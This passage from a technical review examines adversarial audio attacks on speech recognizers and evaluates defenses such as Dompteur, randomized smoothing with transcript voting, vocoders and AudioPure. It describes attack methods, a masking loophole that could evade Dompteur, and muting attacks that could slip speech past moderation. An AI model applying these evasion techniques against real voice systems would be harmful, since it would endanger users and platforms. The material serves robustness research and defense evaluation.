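Eisenhofer and colleagues tested Dompteur against an attacker who knows the whole system and may add any amount of noise. They started from an earlier attack on Kaldi by Schönherr and colleagues and included both of Dompteur's filters in the gradient calculation. They aimed to make the system transcribe each of 50 recordings, about five seconds long, as "send secret financial report". They ran the attack with four step sizes, for up to 2,000 steps each, and kept the least noisy successful result for each recording.

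Dompteur measured noise with the segmental signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the energy of the speech with that of the noise in each 16-millisecond segment and averages the results in decibels. Higher values mean quieter noise, and a negative value means the noise is stronger than the speech.

| System | Successes out of 50 | Mean segmental ratio of the successes | Word error rate on clean speech |
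|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, attack without masking | 50 | 5.8 dB | 5.90% |
| Kaldi, attack hides its noise by masking | 37 | 8.7 dB | 5.90% |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.4 dB | 6.10% |
| Dompteur, Φ = 3 | 50 | 0.9 dB | 6.13% |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 | −4.7 dB | 6.45% |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 | −7.1 dB | 6.68% |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 | −15.6 dB | 7.37% |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 | – | 7.83% |

The paper's introduction states that Dompteur forces attackers to add 24.33 dB of noise on average. This is the difference between 8.71 dB for the masked attack on Kaldi and −15.62 dB for Dompteur at Φ = 12. The first figure is an average over 37 successful attacks and the second over only two, so the comparison covers different recordings and is weak evidence about a typical attack.

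The low success rate is suspicious because the attack had no noise limit. At Φ = 12 the recognizer still transcribes ordinary speech with about 7% errors, so playing the command loudly over the original should usually work. The 48 failures are therefore stronger evidence of a weak search than of a strong defense. Eisenhofer and colleagues point out that the attack had converged, but a search also converges when it gets stuck. They acknowledge that other recordings, other target phrases or new attack strategies might succeed.

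The likely cause is the filter's hard cutoff. The attack sets the gradient to zero for every component that the filter deletes, so the gradient gives no indication that making one of these components louder would help. A larger margin deletes more components, so fewer have a usable gradient. The effect of the step size fits this explanation, since large steps can carry a component over the cutoff by chance. At Φ = 6, the smallest steps succeeded on 10 recordings and the largest on 43. The obvious next test would be a BPDA attack with a gradual cutoff in the backward pass, but the paper does not report one.

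Settings at which the attack nearly always worked give better evidence. At margins of 0, 3 and 6, the attack needed about 2, 5 and 11 dB more noise than the unmasked attack on ordinary Kaldi. Even these figures may be too high, because the paper describes no step that makes a successful example quieter, such as the shrinking noise limit in Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack. The band-pass filter seems to contribute little. In a separate test without the masking filter, the noise level was almost the same for six frequency ranges, from 300–7,000 Hz down to 500–3,000 Hz, because the attack moved its noise into the remaining range.

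The design also leaves a gap, because the filter is applied to the sum of speech and noise. If the speech alone is loud enough in a component, the filter keeps that component and any noise the attacker has added to it. Suppose a speech component has a level of 60 dB and the hearing threshold at that point is 45 dB. The speech is 15 dB above the threshold, so the filter keeps the component even at Φ = 12. A perturbation of 40 dB changes the total by less than 1 dB and is kept too, although it is inaudible under the masking model. An attack could try to hide all its noise in such components. Eisenhofer and colleagues ran the original masked attack against Dompteur and it never succeeded, but that attack put its noise in the places the filter deletes. They did not test an attack that hides noise only in the components the filter keeps.

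### The listening test

Eisenhofer and colleagues also recruited 355 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to rate sound quality from 0 to 100. Each person heard six sets of recordings, two each of speech, music and birdsong. A set contained the original, an adversarial example with masked noise made against ordinary Kaldi, examples made against Dompteur at Φ = 0, 6 and 12, and a deliberately noisier version. The researchers chose the recordings whose examples at Φ = 12 were cleanest, which favored the attacker, but the attack had produced only two speech examples at that margin.

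The version that people heard explained 82% of the variation in ratings for speech, 76% for music and 69% for birdsong. The paper concludes that Dompteur pushes attacks clearly into the audible range. But this calculation includes the original and the deliberately noisy version, which listeners would have rated differently even if all four adversarial examples had sounded alike. The conclusion is easy to believe at Φ = 12, where the noise was much stronger than the speech, but less certain at the smaller margins, where the attack was more reliable.

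Masking models are approximate, and here the error helps Dompteur. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) tested masked noise that could survive room acoustics. Listeners asked to pick out the clean recording still did so 89% of the time, compared with 97% when the noise was not masked. Because masked noise can still be audible, *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) lowered every threshold by 12 dB. Most listeners then could not hear the noise, though results varied between people and recordings. If people can hear some noise below the model's thresholds, noise above them should be more obvious.

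But audible noise does not necessarily alert anyone. Participants in the Dompteur study had the original for comparison, whereas the owner of a voice assistant hears a recording once and has no reason to suspect it. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) describes an attack that aims to keep the recording usable rather than to make the noise imperceptible. It compares the noise to the background in a café or on a street, where people routinely listen to speech. Dompteur does not stop an attack like this unless someone is listening and finds the noise suspicious.

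### What each measure misses

Most papers report a numerical measure of audibility instead of running a listening test. A hypothetical two-second clip, sampled 16,000 times per second, shows how these measures differ. The first second is speech, with a peak of 12,000 and a root-mean-square (RMS) level of 3,000 in 16-bit units. The rest is a pause with an RMS level of 10. An attacker adds a hiss that switches at random between +100 and −100 throughout the clip.

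| Measure | Calculation | Value for this clip | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sample change | Peak of the perturbation | 100 | Level of the speech; length and pitch of the noise |
| Euclidean norm | Square root of the summed squared changes | 17,889 | Level of the speech; where the noise falls. It also grows with the length of the clip |
| Relative loudness | Peak of the perturbation compared with peak of the speech | −41.6 dB | Everything except two samples |
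| Signal-to-noise ratio of the whole clip | Total energy of the recording compared with that of the noise | 26.5 dB | Where the noise falls |
| Segmental signal-to-noise ratio | The same ratio for each short segment, averaged in decibels | 4.8 dB | Pitch and masking |

The hiss is 20 dB stronger than the background in the pause, so people would probably hear it there. But its relative loudness is about 10 dB lower than the average for the 2018 attack, and only the segmental ratio suggests a problem. If the attacker put all the noise energy into the spoken second, the Euclidean norm and the whole-clip ratio would not change. The largest sample change and the relative loudness would increase, even though the speech would now mask much of the hiss.

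Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, found this problem in a real attack. Their noise patterns make a classifier of one-word commands fail, and each pattern had to work on many recordings of the same word. The average relative loudness was below −40 dB for every spoken command, while earlier work had treated −32 dB as acceptable. Outside the spoken word, however, the noise's average level was less than 20 dB below the recording's in about half of the cases. One perturbation on the study's website of sound examples measures −32 dB by the usual method and −7 dB by theirs.

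Eighteen people then took an ABX test, in which a listener hears a clean and an altered version of a recording and must say which one a third clip matches. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The listeners were right in 97% of trials with quiet recordings, 92% with medium ones and 56% with loud ones, with 36 trials at each level. The noise bothered people, but they still understood the words and identified about 94% of the commands correctly.

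The segmental ratio accounts for pauses, but it depends heavily on the kind of recording. The unmasked attack on ordinary Kaldi scored 5.8 dB on speech and 23.3 dB on music. Eisenhofer and colleagues say the examples sounded similarly distorted and attribute the gap to music's wider range of levels. Two perturbations with equal energy can also sound different. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), 20 listeners consistently rated adversarial noise as less disturbing than white noise of the same energy.

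Speech-quality scores go further by comparing the altered recording with the original through a model of hearing. The best known is PESQ, which runs from about −0.5 to 4.5 and comes from a telephone standard, *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001), published by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Researchers still use PESQ, although the ITU deleted the standard as out of date in January 2024 and refers users to its successor, POLQA. *TransferBreaker* (2026) reports a PESQ score of 3.0 for adversarial recordings with a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 dB, and attributes most of the loss to a steady hiss that may be faintly audible between words.

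POLQA scores can conflict with the masking model. Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, attacked software that removes background noise from speech, and used the masking code published with Dompteur to hide their perturbations. For one speech enhancement model, they tightened the masking rule from a tolerance of 40 dB to zero under the same energy limit. The POLQA quality score worsened from 2.96 to 2.58, while an intelligibility score barely changed. The perturbation also had more energy under the stricter rule. Without a listening test, it is unclear whether the masking failed or POLQA underestimated its effect.

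An attacker can also fool neural networks trained to predict listener ratings. In *Attacking UTMOS*, Huang and Toda (2026) optimized recordings so that a popular network of this kind kept giving high scores while PESQ scores fell. Schwarzer and colleagues used such networks to guide their attack, which learned to fool the network instead of making speech unintelligible. They would have considered PESQ, but its owners did not grant them a license.

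### Converting between budgets

Some papers state the perturbation budget on a scale where full amplitude is 1, and others in 16-bit sample values, which run to 32,768. Multiplying a budget on the first scale by 32,768 converts it to 16-bit values. The last column assumes speech that peaks at 15,000, about the level Hussain and colleagues' figures imply for their clips.

| Budget on a scale of 1 | Budget in 16-bit units | Relative loudness at a speech peak of 15,000 |
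|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 66 | −47 dB |
| 0.005 | 164 | −39 dB |
| 0.015 | 490 | −30 dB |
| 0.031 | 1,000 | −24 dB |
| 0.122 | 4,000 | −12 dB |

Chen and colleagues used a bound of 0.002 for most of their speaker-recognition attacks, while WaveGuard's adaptive test used bounds of 500, 1,000 and 4,000. On the same scale, the largest of these is 61 times the bound Chen and colleagues used, or about 36 dB higher. Robustness at 0.002 therefore doesn't show that a defense would withstand an attacker who may use 500. WaveGuard's own mel inversion defense mostly held up at 500 but failed at 4,000.

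The last column would also change with different clips. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (2019) lists a relative loudness of −19.3 dB for a budget of 1,024, while a perturbation of 1,000 in the WaveGuard test measured −23.5 dB. The budgets are almost equal, so the difference of about 4 dB must come mainly from quieter recordings in the 2019 paper.

Robustness depends on the attacker's goal, even when the budget and the clips are the same. In the WaveGuard test, the attack on undefended DeepSpeech made changes whose largest value in each clip averaged 81 units. With a budget of 66, many of those attacks would probably have failed, and DeepSpeech would have looked partly robust without any defense. In the test by Wu and colleagues, 66 units were enough to reduce an undefended digit classifier to 1% accuracy. Any wrong digit counted as a success in that test,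 while the attack on DeepSpeech had to produce an exact phrase.

Eisenhofer and colleagues also ran 400 attacks on Dompteur at Φ = 0 with targets of different lengths. The noise increased with target length up to about 12 speech sounds per second of audio. Their main test used 4.8 per second, a rate they chose to make the attack easy. The results of that test can't be added to the table above because a segmental ratio can't be converted to a largest sample change without the recordings.

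### How well the numbers match listeners

The largest recent comparison of measures with listeners' judgments used music. Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, took ten-second clips from 1,000 tracks and produced 18,000 pairs of original and altered music. The alterations were two kinds of random noise, noise in a single frequency band, pitch changes, speed changes, and compression of the loudness range. Two hundred volunteers rated how similar the two versions sounded, with at least five ratings per pair. In a second task, volunteers made 45,000 judgments about which of two altered versions of a clip sounded closer to the original.

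Liu and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the listeners, where 1 means both put the pairs in the same order and 0 means no relation. On the similarity ratings, the correlations ranged from 0.18 for the signal-to-noise ratio to 0.35 for a distance between the internal features of a neural network trained on music. On the choices between two versions, which are less sensitive to how people use a rating scale, the same distance reached 0.44. Three models made for judging speech scored between 0.21 and 0.27. Their own measure, which they trained on top of the music network, reached 0.65.

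These correlations may not apply to adversarial speech. Liu and colleagues did not optimize any of the alterations against a model, and some are changes that few attackers would make. A pitch shift of up to five semitones, for example, replaces nearly the whole waveform, so a signal-to-noise ratio describes it poorly. Music also tends to have fewer silent gaps than speech, and quiet noise is easiest to notice in pauses. Some of the models were made for speech, not music.

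A smaller study of speech suggests that mixing different kinds of alteration accounts for much of the poor match between these measures and listeners' judgments. In *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023), 30 students compared 90 altered speech clips with the originals. When the alteration was random noise, the Euclidean norm and the largest sample change gave almost the same ranking of the clips as the students' judgments, with correlations of −0.93 and −0.92 (negative because more change meant less similarity). The correlations weakened to −0.28 and −0.48 for added environmental sounds, such as wind or traffic, and were close to zero for changes in pitch or rhythm. Across all 90 clips, the correlation for the signal-to-noise ratio was only 0.13. But the students judged how similar the speaker sounded, so the study does not directly measure whether they noticed the noise.

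A norm may therefore be adequate for comparing two perturbations of the same kind on the same recordings. It is much less reliable for comparing plain hiss with noise shaped by a masking model, which is the comparison needed to test Dompteur.

### The comparison with images

Norms describe human vision poorly as well. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can greatly change many of its pixel values, yet people see the same picture. Schwarzer and colleagues give a similar example for sound, where a delay of a few milliseconds causes a very large squared error but almost no loss of intelligibility. But image researchers mostly use the same norm limits, so a reader can compare two defenses even if the limit only roughly matches what people notice.

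A shared limit is harder to choose for audio. Recordings differ in level and listeners set their own volume, so a perturbation of the same amplitude can be inaudible in one clip and obvious in another. A limit in decibels relative to the speech corrects for the recording's level but does not account for pauses. In *how to fool audio models for ai*, from the University of the Basque Country, Vadillo says that different kinds of audio will probably need different measures. Until those exist, researchers can make their results easier to compare by publishing their adversarial recordings, as Eisenhofer and colleagues did, so that others can listen to them and calculate any measure they prefer.

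## Randomized smoothing by transcript voting and the effect of sequence outputs

The evidence for Dompteur and WaveGuard is only as strong as the attacks their designers tried. Randomized smoothing, by contrast, is supported partly by a proof. For a classifier, it guarantees that no perturbation below a certain size changes the output, however the attacker finds it, so useless gradients cannot inflate the result. But a speech recognizer outputs a sentence instead of a label, which complicates the method and weakens the guarantee.

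### The guarantee for a classifier

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. It adds Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ to the input and returns the label that f gives most often:

g(x) = the label c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c)

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the defender runs f on many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote.

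Suppose there are two labels and f returns label A for a share p of the noisy copies, where p is above one half. An attacker who adds a perturbation d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by a distance ‖d‖. The proof makes no assumption about f, so it considers the worst classifier possible, which turns out to have a flat boundary at right angles to d. Along that direction the noise is an ordinary bell curve, and the boundary lies σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from its center, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. After the shift, the share of copies with label A is therefore at least

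Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖d‖/σ)

This stays above one half, and the vote stays the same, as long as ‖d‖ is smaller than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). With more than two labels, the guaranteed radius is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common label and the runner-up. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the input harder to classify. On the image dataset ImageNet, one smoothed classifier had 67% accuracy on clean images and a guaranteed accuracy of 49% against any perturbation with a Euclidean norm below 0.5.

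The method works unchanged for one-word commands, but the radii are small. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, used 10,000 noisy copies per clip. At σ = 0.02, the classifier gave the right label with some guaranteed radius on 92% of clips. The median radius matched a perturbation 66 dB quieter than the recording. This was the largest radius the test could have shown, because even if all 10,000 copies agree, they establish only that p is at least about 0.9993, which limits the radius to 3.2σ. Park and colleagues also warn that the guarantee covers only the representation that receives the noise, so adding noise to a mel spectrogram gives a radius for spectrograms that does not convert into one for waveforms.

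### Voting on transcripts

Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, found that a majority vote does not work for transcripts. Even with their most stable models, 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts. On DeepSpeech 2, voting on whole sentences across 100 copies gave a word error rate of 27% at σ = 0.01, the same as transcribing a single noisy copy. Averaging the network's output scores over the copies gave 25%, but they worried that an attacker could make the network so confident on a few copies that those copies would dominate the average.

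Olivier and Raj instead chose ROVER, a 1997 method that combines the outputs of several recognizers by voting word by word. To match corresponding words, ROVER starts with one transcript and aligns each of the others to it with the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions, using the time at which each word occurs in the recording. It then keeps the most frequent word at each position. For example, if three copies give "turn on a light", "burn on the light" and "turn the light", the vote gives "turn on the light", which is not among the three. They used 16 copies because voting time grows faster than the number of copies.

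The defense also has to limit the transcription errors that the noise causes. One version fine-tunes DeepSpeech 2 on noisy speech. The other leaves the recognizer unchanged and first passes the audio through a speech-enhancement filter that estimates and reduces the noise. On clean speech with no added noise, DeepSpeech 2 had a word error rate of 9.7%. Adding noise without any other change raised the rate to 27% at σ = 0.01 and 63% at σ = 0.02. Fine-tuning with voting reduced these rates to 9% and 12%, and the filter with voting reduced them to 14% and 26%.

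### The adaptive tests

Olivier and Raj gave the attacker full knowledge of the defense. The attack passed gradients straight through the enhancement filter and averaged them over 16 noisy copies at each step. They ran a 50-step untargeted PGD attack at several noise levels, and the 2018 targeted attack with no limit on the perturbation. The table gives their results for DeepSpeech 2 on 100 LibriSpeech recordings. A lower signal-to-noise ratio means a louder perturbation.

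| Defense | Word error rate, no attack | Under PGD at 35 dB | Under PGD at 25 dB | Signal-to-noise ratio of the targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 63% | 100% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 59% | 79% | 16 dB |
| Fine-tuning only, σ = 0.01 | 12% | 50% | 82% | 19 dB |
| Fine-tuning and noise, no vote, σ = 0.01 | 11% | 30% | 57% | 14 dB |
| Fine-tuning, noise and vote, σ = 0.01 | 9% | 31% | 59% | 14 dB |
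| Fine-tuning, noise and vote, σ = 0.02 | 14% | 34% | 60% | 8 dB |
| Filter, noise and vote, σ = 0.02 | 36% | 40% | 56% | 5 dB |

The targeted attack still produced its target phrases, with word error rates of 6% to 11% against them in the smoothed systems shown here, but it needed perturbations 13 to 22 dB louder than without a defense. At σ = 0.01, however, the trained defense was only 2 dB better than MP3 compression.

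The vote made almost no difference to robustness. Error rates under attack were within a few points of each other with and without it, and the targeted attack needed the same amount of perturbation. The resistance to attacks comes from the added noise and the training on noisy speech. The vote mainly recovers some of the accuracy on ordinary speech that the system loses because of the added noise.

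Olivier and Raj claim that their strongest defense is robust to all attacks that use inaudible noise. They say people would typically find it hard to hear a perturbation with a signal-to-noise ratio above 20 to 25 dB. By that standard, the claim holds only for attacks that try to make the model output a chosen phrase. Under the untargeted attack at 25 dB, every version of the defense got more than half of the words wrong.

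The untargeted results probably also understate what an attacker could do. Averaging gradients over noisy copies raised the error rate by only about 5 to 7 points at the three quietest settings, and Olivier and Raj report no runs with more steps or more copies. Such tuning had removed about 25 points of apparent robustness in Chen and colleagues' speaker-recognition tests. Small errors in the paper also make the attack hard to check. For example, the printed formula for the PGD budget omits a division by the square root of the number of samples. As printed, it would allow perturbations about five times as strong as the speech in a five-second clip, even at 35 dB, so the code presumably differs from it.

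### What the proof covers

Olivier and Raj prove a guarantee by turning the transcript into a yes-or-no label. They fix a reference sentence s and a threshold k, and check whether the word error rate between a noisy copy's transcript and s is below k. If the answer is yes for a share p of the noisy copies, the classifier proof guarantees that, under any perturbation smaller than σ·Φ⁻¹(p), more than half of the noisy copies will still have a word error rate below k.

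The proof covers the transcripts of individual noisy copies, not the sentence that ROVER assembles from 16 of them. In practice, s is the recognizer's own output, which may already be wrong. The proof also doesn't account for which words change. With a threshold of 0.2, a ten-word sentence may contain one error, and that error could be a missing "not".

The radius would also be tiny. For a five-second clip of 80,000 samples, with σ = 0.01 and a generous p of 0.99, the guaranteed radius is 0.01 × 2.33 = 0.0233. Spread evenly over the clip, this is a change of about 3 units per sample in 16-bit audio, whereas the defender's own noise has a standard deviation of 328 units. The guarantee would therefore cover perturbations about 42 dB quieter than the noise. Olivier and Raj put the speech 10 to 14 dB above the noise, so these perturbations would be more than 50 dB quieter than the speech. The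 quietest attack in the table, at 35 dB, is far outside this range.

Olivier and Raj never computed the guarantee for any recording, because it would take tens of thousands of passes through the recognizer per sentence. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) names this computing time as the main weakness of randomized smoothing. Without a computed guarantee, the percentages in the table above only show how the method performed against two particular attacks. Yet Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models*, write that the method "certified ASR transcripts under inaudible-noise budgets".

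A different proof would cover the final output. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) replaces the vote with a search for the output that has the smallest median distance to the others, and bounds how far an attacker can move it. The bound is three times the radius of a ball around that output that contains a large enough share of the noisy outputs. The distance must be symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, as the number of word edits does. If the radius is four words for a 20-word sentence, an attacker could still change 12 of the words without violating the guarantee.

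Shamsaie and Modarressi defend a voice assistant that listens and speaks at the same time. A judge sorts its replies into a limited set of meanings, so a majority vote works again. Their guarantee uses 1,000 noisy copies and covers perturbations up to about 26 dB below the modeled threshold of hearing. Their attacks were louder, ranging from 20 dB below the threshold to the threshold itself. The more impressive result, a drop in successful hijackings from 91.7% to 8.3%, comes from a version that adds no noise in use and has no guarantee. The attacks also used straight-through gradients for the system's codebooks, a method that Prescott and colleagues had found weak against neural codecs.

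### A vocoder attacked together with the recognizer

Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, tested smoothing without a vote on DeepSpeech 2 and on Espresso, a more accurate Transformer-based recognizer. They measured the word error rate against both the speaker's words and the attacker's target. Without a defense, a targeted attack that hides its noise by masking had an error rate against the target of 5.1% on DeepSpeech 2 and 4.0% on Espresso. With noise at σ = 0.01 and training on noisy speech, these rose to 86.7% for DeepSpeech 2 and 26.4% for Espresso. The error rate against the speaker's words was close to 100% in both cases.

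The gap between the two recognizers may come mostly from the attack. On DeepSpeech 2, the attack could change each sample by at most 0.01 on a scale of 1, while on Espresso it started with a limit of 0.75. Olivier and Raj call the evaluation incomplete because the attack also did not average gradients over the noise. Their own attack on DeepSpeech 2, which did average gradients and had no limit, got within 8% of the target against noise of the same strength.

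Żelasko and colleagues had more success with a vocoder, a neural network that generates a waveform from a mel spectrogram. It is a learned version of WaveGuard's mel inversion, but the recognizer transcribes only the rebuilt audio, without comparing transcripts. Against an attacker who ignored the vocoder, it blocked the target phrase completely and restored much of the speech. Combined with training on noisy speech, it kept the word error rate at 37.2% on DeepSpeech 2 and 15.8% on Espresso.

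A vocoder is a neural network, so an attacker who has a copy can compute gradients through it. Żelasko and colleagues used this to attack the vocoder and DeepSpeech 2 jointly. The error against the speaker's words rose from 37.2% to 97.6%, so the vocoder no longer preserved the speech. The error against the attacker's phrase was still 93.0%, and they conclude that the vocoder seems able to keep the recognizer from outputting that phrase.

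This conclusion depends on a short attack with a small perturbation limit. For DeepSpeech 2, Żelasko and colleagues list 100 steps for the stage that searches for a working perturbation, compared with 5,000 in WaveGuard's adaptive test. Their limit of 0.01 equals 328 units in 16-bit audio. WaveGuard's mel inversion also prevented exact matches at a limit of 500 and failed only at much higher limits. Żelasko and colleagues did not raise the limit to find where the vocoder would fail. They also did not run the joint attack on Espresso because of the computation required, so the 15.8% applies only to an attacker who does not know about the vocoder.

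### Do sequence outputs make attacks harder?

Hussain and colleagues offer a general reason why a defense that fails for images might work for speech. An attacker targeting an image classifier needs it to give the same wrong label for an image and its transformed copy. A speech recognizer produces an output for every time step, and each output also depends on the surrounding sound, so the attacker must make the original and the transformed recording match the target at all time steps. Hussain and colleagues think this is why their attack needed so much noise even against simple transformations.

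The temporal-dependency detector should then have been very hard to evade. The attack by Tramèr and colleagues had to control four transcripts at once, one of the whole recording and three of shortened versions, yet this made the perturbation only about 1 dB louder. WaveGuard's results are also mixed, since evading its filter required a similarly small increase in loudness.

The attacker also has less to match than the argument implies. The CTC loss sums the probabilities of all alignments that give the target phrase, so the original and transformed recordings can produce the same words with different timing. A longer recording also gives the attacker more samples to change, which offsets some of the extra difficulty of a longer target.

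A better explanation is how much the transformation changes the waveform and how well the attacker can compute gradients through it. Cutting off the end of a recording leaves the remaining samples unchanged, and the attack through WaveGuard's filter worked even with straight-through gradients. Mel inversion and LPC rebuild every sample, and straight-through gradients failed on them. The same kind of failure occurs without sequence outputs, since constant-bit-rate codecs defeated the BPDA attacks of Chen and colleagues on a system that outputs only a speaker's name.

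A weaker version of the argument may still be right, namely that long targets make a difficult transformation even harder to attack. In the Dompteur tests, attacks needed more noise as the target phrase became longer, up to a point. Testing the weaker version would require varying the length of the target while keeping the recordings and the transformation fixed. WaveGuard's adaptive test used four target phrases, from "hey google" to "hey google cancel my medical appointment", but the main results average over all four.

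Sequence outputs probably make untargeted attacks easier. Unlike a classifier, which outputs a single label, a speech recognizer has to get every word right, and the attacker can choose whichever words are easiest to change.

### What counts as a successful attack

An attack on a classifier clearly succeeds when it changes the label, but researchers count success on transcripts in several ways. The strictest is an exact match with the target phrase. At a limit of 1,000, none of the LPC copies in WaveGuard's test matched the target exactly, but their average character error rate against the target was only 0.29. Hussain and colleagues counted an untargeted attack as successful when the character error rate between the transcripts of the original and altered recordings was above 0.5.

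An empty transcript has a word error rate of 100%, the same as a sentence in which every word is wrong. Extra words can push the rate above 100%. Olivier and Raj cap it at 100%, while Żelasko and colleagues do not and report one result of 486%, so the two papers' averages are not directly comparable.

In the test by Olivier and Raj, an untargeted perturbation at 25 dB left the undefended recognizer with no correct words on average. Tramèr and colleagues call untargeted attacks on speech "uninteresting" because they typically just cause misspellings, which may be a fair description of very quiet attacks. Errors matter when other software acts on the transcript. Olivier and Raj give the example of an attack that makes a platform's recognizer transcribe a harmless recording as hateful, so that the platform bans the recording's author.

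Suppressed speech is a more serious case. Tramèr and colleagues raise it only in an exercise on how much distortion an attacker needs to get an empty transcript. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) developed the attack that Wong and Shen later tried to filter out, which mutes Whisper with a snippet of noise. The attack counted as successful only if the transcript was empty, and it succeeded between 97.8% and 99.7% of the time on eight versions of Whisper. Someone could use such an attack to get hate speech past automatic moderation, or to protect a private conversation from automatic transcription.

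Their definition of a successful attack is so strict that it hides damage. On one version of Whisper, the recordings where the attack counted as a failure averaged 43 transcribed words without the attack and 25 with it, a drop of about 40%.

An invented example shows how the measures can conflict. Someone tells a smart lock "please do not unlock the back door tonight", and an attacker wants the transcript "please unlock the back door tonight". The table compares four possible transcripts.

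| Transcript under attack | Exact match with the target | Word error rate against the target | Word error rate against the speech | Character error rate against the speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "please unlock the back door tonight" | Yes | 0% | 25% | 0.17 |
| "please do unlock the back door tonight" | No | 17% | 13% | 0.10 |
| "pleas do not unlok the bak dor tonite" | No | 117% | 63% | 0.17 |
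| (empty) | No | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

Only the first attack succeeds by exact match, and only the empty transcript succeeds if the criterion is a character error rate above 0.5. The misspelled transcript has the same character error rate as the attacker's exact command and a much higher word error rate, although a reader would understand it correctly. The second transcript would open the door, even though it is not an exact match and has the lowest error rates against the speech.

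Reporting the error against both the target and the speech, as Żelasko and colleagues do, would show that the second transcript is close to the attacker's goal. But no edit distance would show that the missing word reverses the meaning. To catch this, a test would need to check what the lock does with each transcript, much as Shamsaie and Modarressi use a judge to sort their assistant's replies by meaning.

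## AudioPure and diffusion purification

In Olivier and Raj's tests, random noise gave the recognizer most of its resistance to attack but also damaged the speech. Purification tries to keep that resistance while repairing the speech. The defender adds noise to every recording, removes it with a generative model, and passes the cleaned audio to the protected system. AudioPure, which Wu and colleagues published in 2023, does this with a diffusion model. In their test on spoken digits, it kept 84% accuracy under an adaptive attack that reduced accuracy with simple filters to 1%. That figure is reliable only if the attack was strong, and later tests of similar image defenses give reasons to doubt it.

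### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model learns to undo the gradual addition of noise. During training, its network receives recordings with known amounts of Gaussian noise and learns to estimate the noise in each one. To generate new speech, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at every step. AudioPure uses DiffWave, a speech generator with 200 steps, but runs only the last few. It first mixes the incoming recording x with noise:

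xₙ = √ᾱₙ · x + √(1 − ᾱₙ) · z

Here z is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and n is the number of steps. Each step k has a small constant βₖ that sets how much noise it adds, and ᾱₙ is the product of (1 − β₁), (1 − β₂) and so on up to (1 − βₙ). DiffWave then works back to step 0, one step at a time:

xₙ₋₁ = [xₙ − βₙ/√(1 − ᾱₙ) · ε(xₙ, n)] / √(1 − βₙ) + σₙ · z′

The network's estimate of the noise is ε, and the last term adds some fresh noise z′.

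By default, AudioPure uses three diffusion steps. Wu and colleagues also trained a 200-step model for spectrograms, with β rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. If DiffWave has the same schedule, three steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.024 on a scale where full amplitude is 1. This is about 12 times the most an attacker could change each sample in the main test (0.002), so the noise should mask the perturbation. More steps would mask larger perturbations but also lose more of the speech. The classifier behind the purifier needs no retraining, but processing a one-second clip takes about 1.0 seconds instead of 0.1.

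### The test on spoken digits

Wu and colleagues ran PGD through the whole system, including the purifier. They limited the perturbation to either 0.002 per sample or a Euclidean norm of 0.253, which is the norm of a change of 0.002 in all 16,000 samples of a one-second clip. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Defense | No attack | 10 steps, sample limit | 100 steps, sample limit | 100 steps, Euclidean limit | Black-box attack (FAKEBOB) |
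|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| Adversarial training | 100 | 86 | 71 | 65 | 92 |
| AudioPure | 97 | 89 | 84 | 84 | 86 |
| Same method applied to the spectrogram | 99 | 92 | 71 | 49 | – |

Under the 100-step attack, AudioPure's accuracy was 13 points higher than adversarial training's with the sample limit and 19 points higher with the Euclidean limit. Adversarial training had used only examples with the sample limit, which may explain part of the second gap. The spectrogram version was more accurate than AudioPure after 10 steps but 13 points less accurate after 100, so a short attack is not enough to evaluate a defense. Wu and colleagues tested up to 150 steps, and AudioPure's accuracy stopped falling after about 70.

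Because AudioPure adds new noise on every run, its evaluation also included an attack using expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over several random draws. The reported accuracy barely changed when the attack averaged over more draws. A robust defense would give this result, but so would an attack whose gradients all had the same error, because averaging removes only the random part of an error.

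Other results in the paper are less reassuring. On a second dataset of four spoken keywords, a 10-step attack reduced accuracy to 61%. On the digits, with five purification steps, accuracy was 96% without an attack. Under a 10-step attack, it was 84%, 83% and 84% at perturbation budgets of 0.002, 0.004 and 0.008. Quadrupling the budget should usually make an attack more effective, so this attack was probably not using the larger budget well. It did work at still larger budgets, and accuracy fell to 0% at 0.05.

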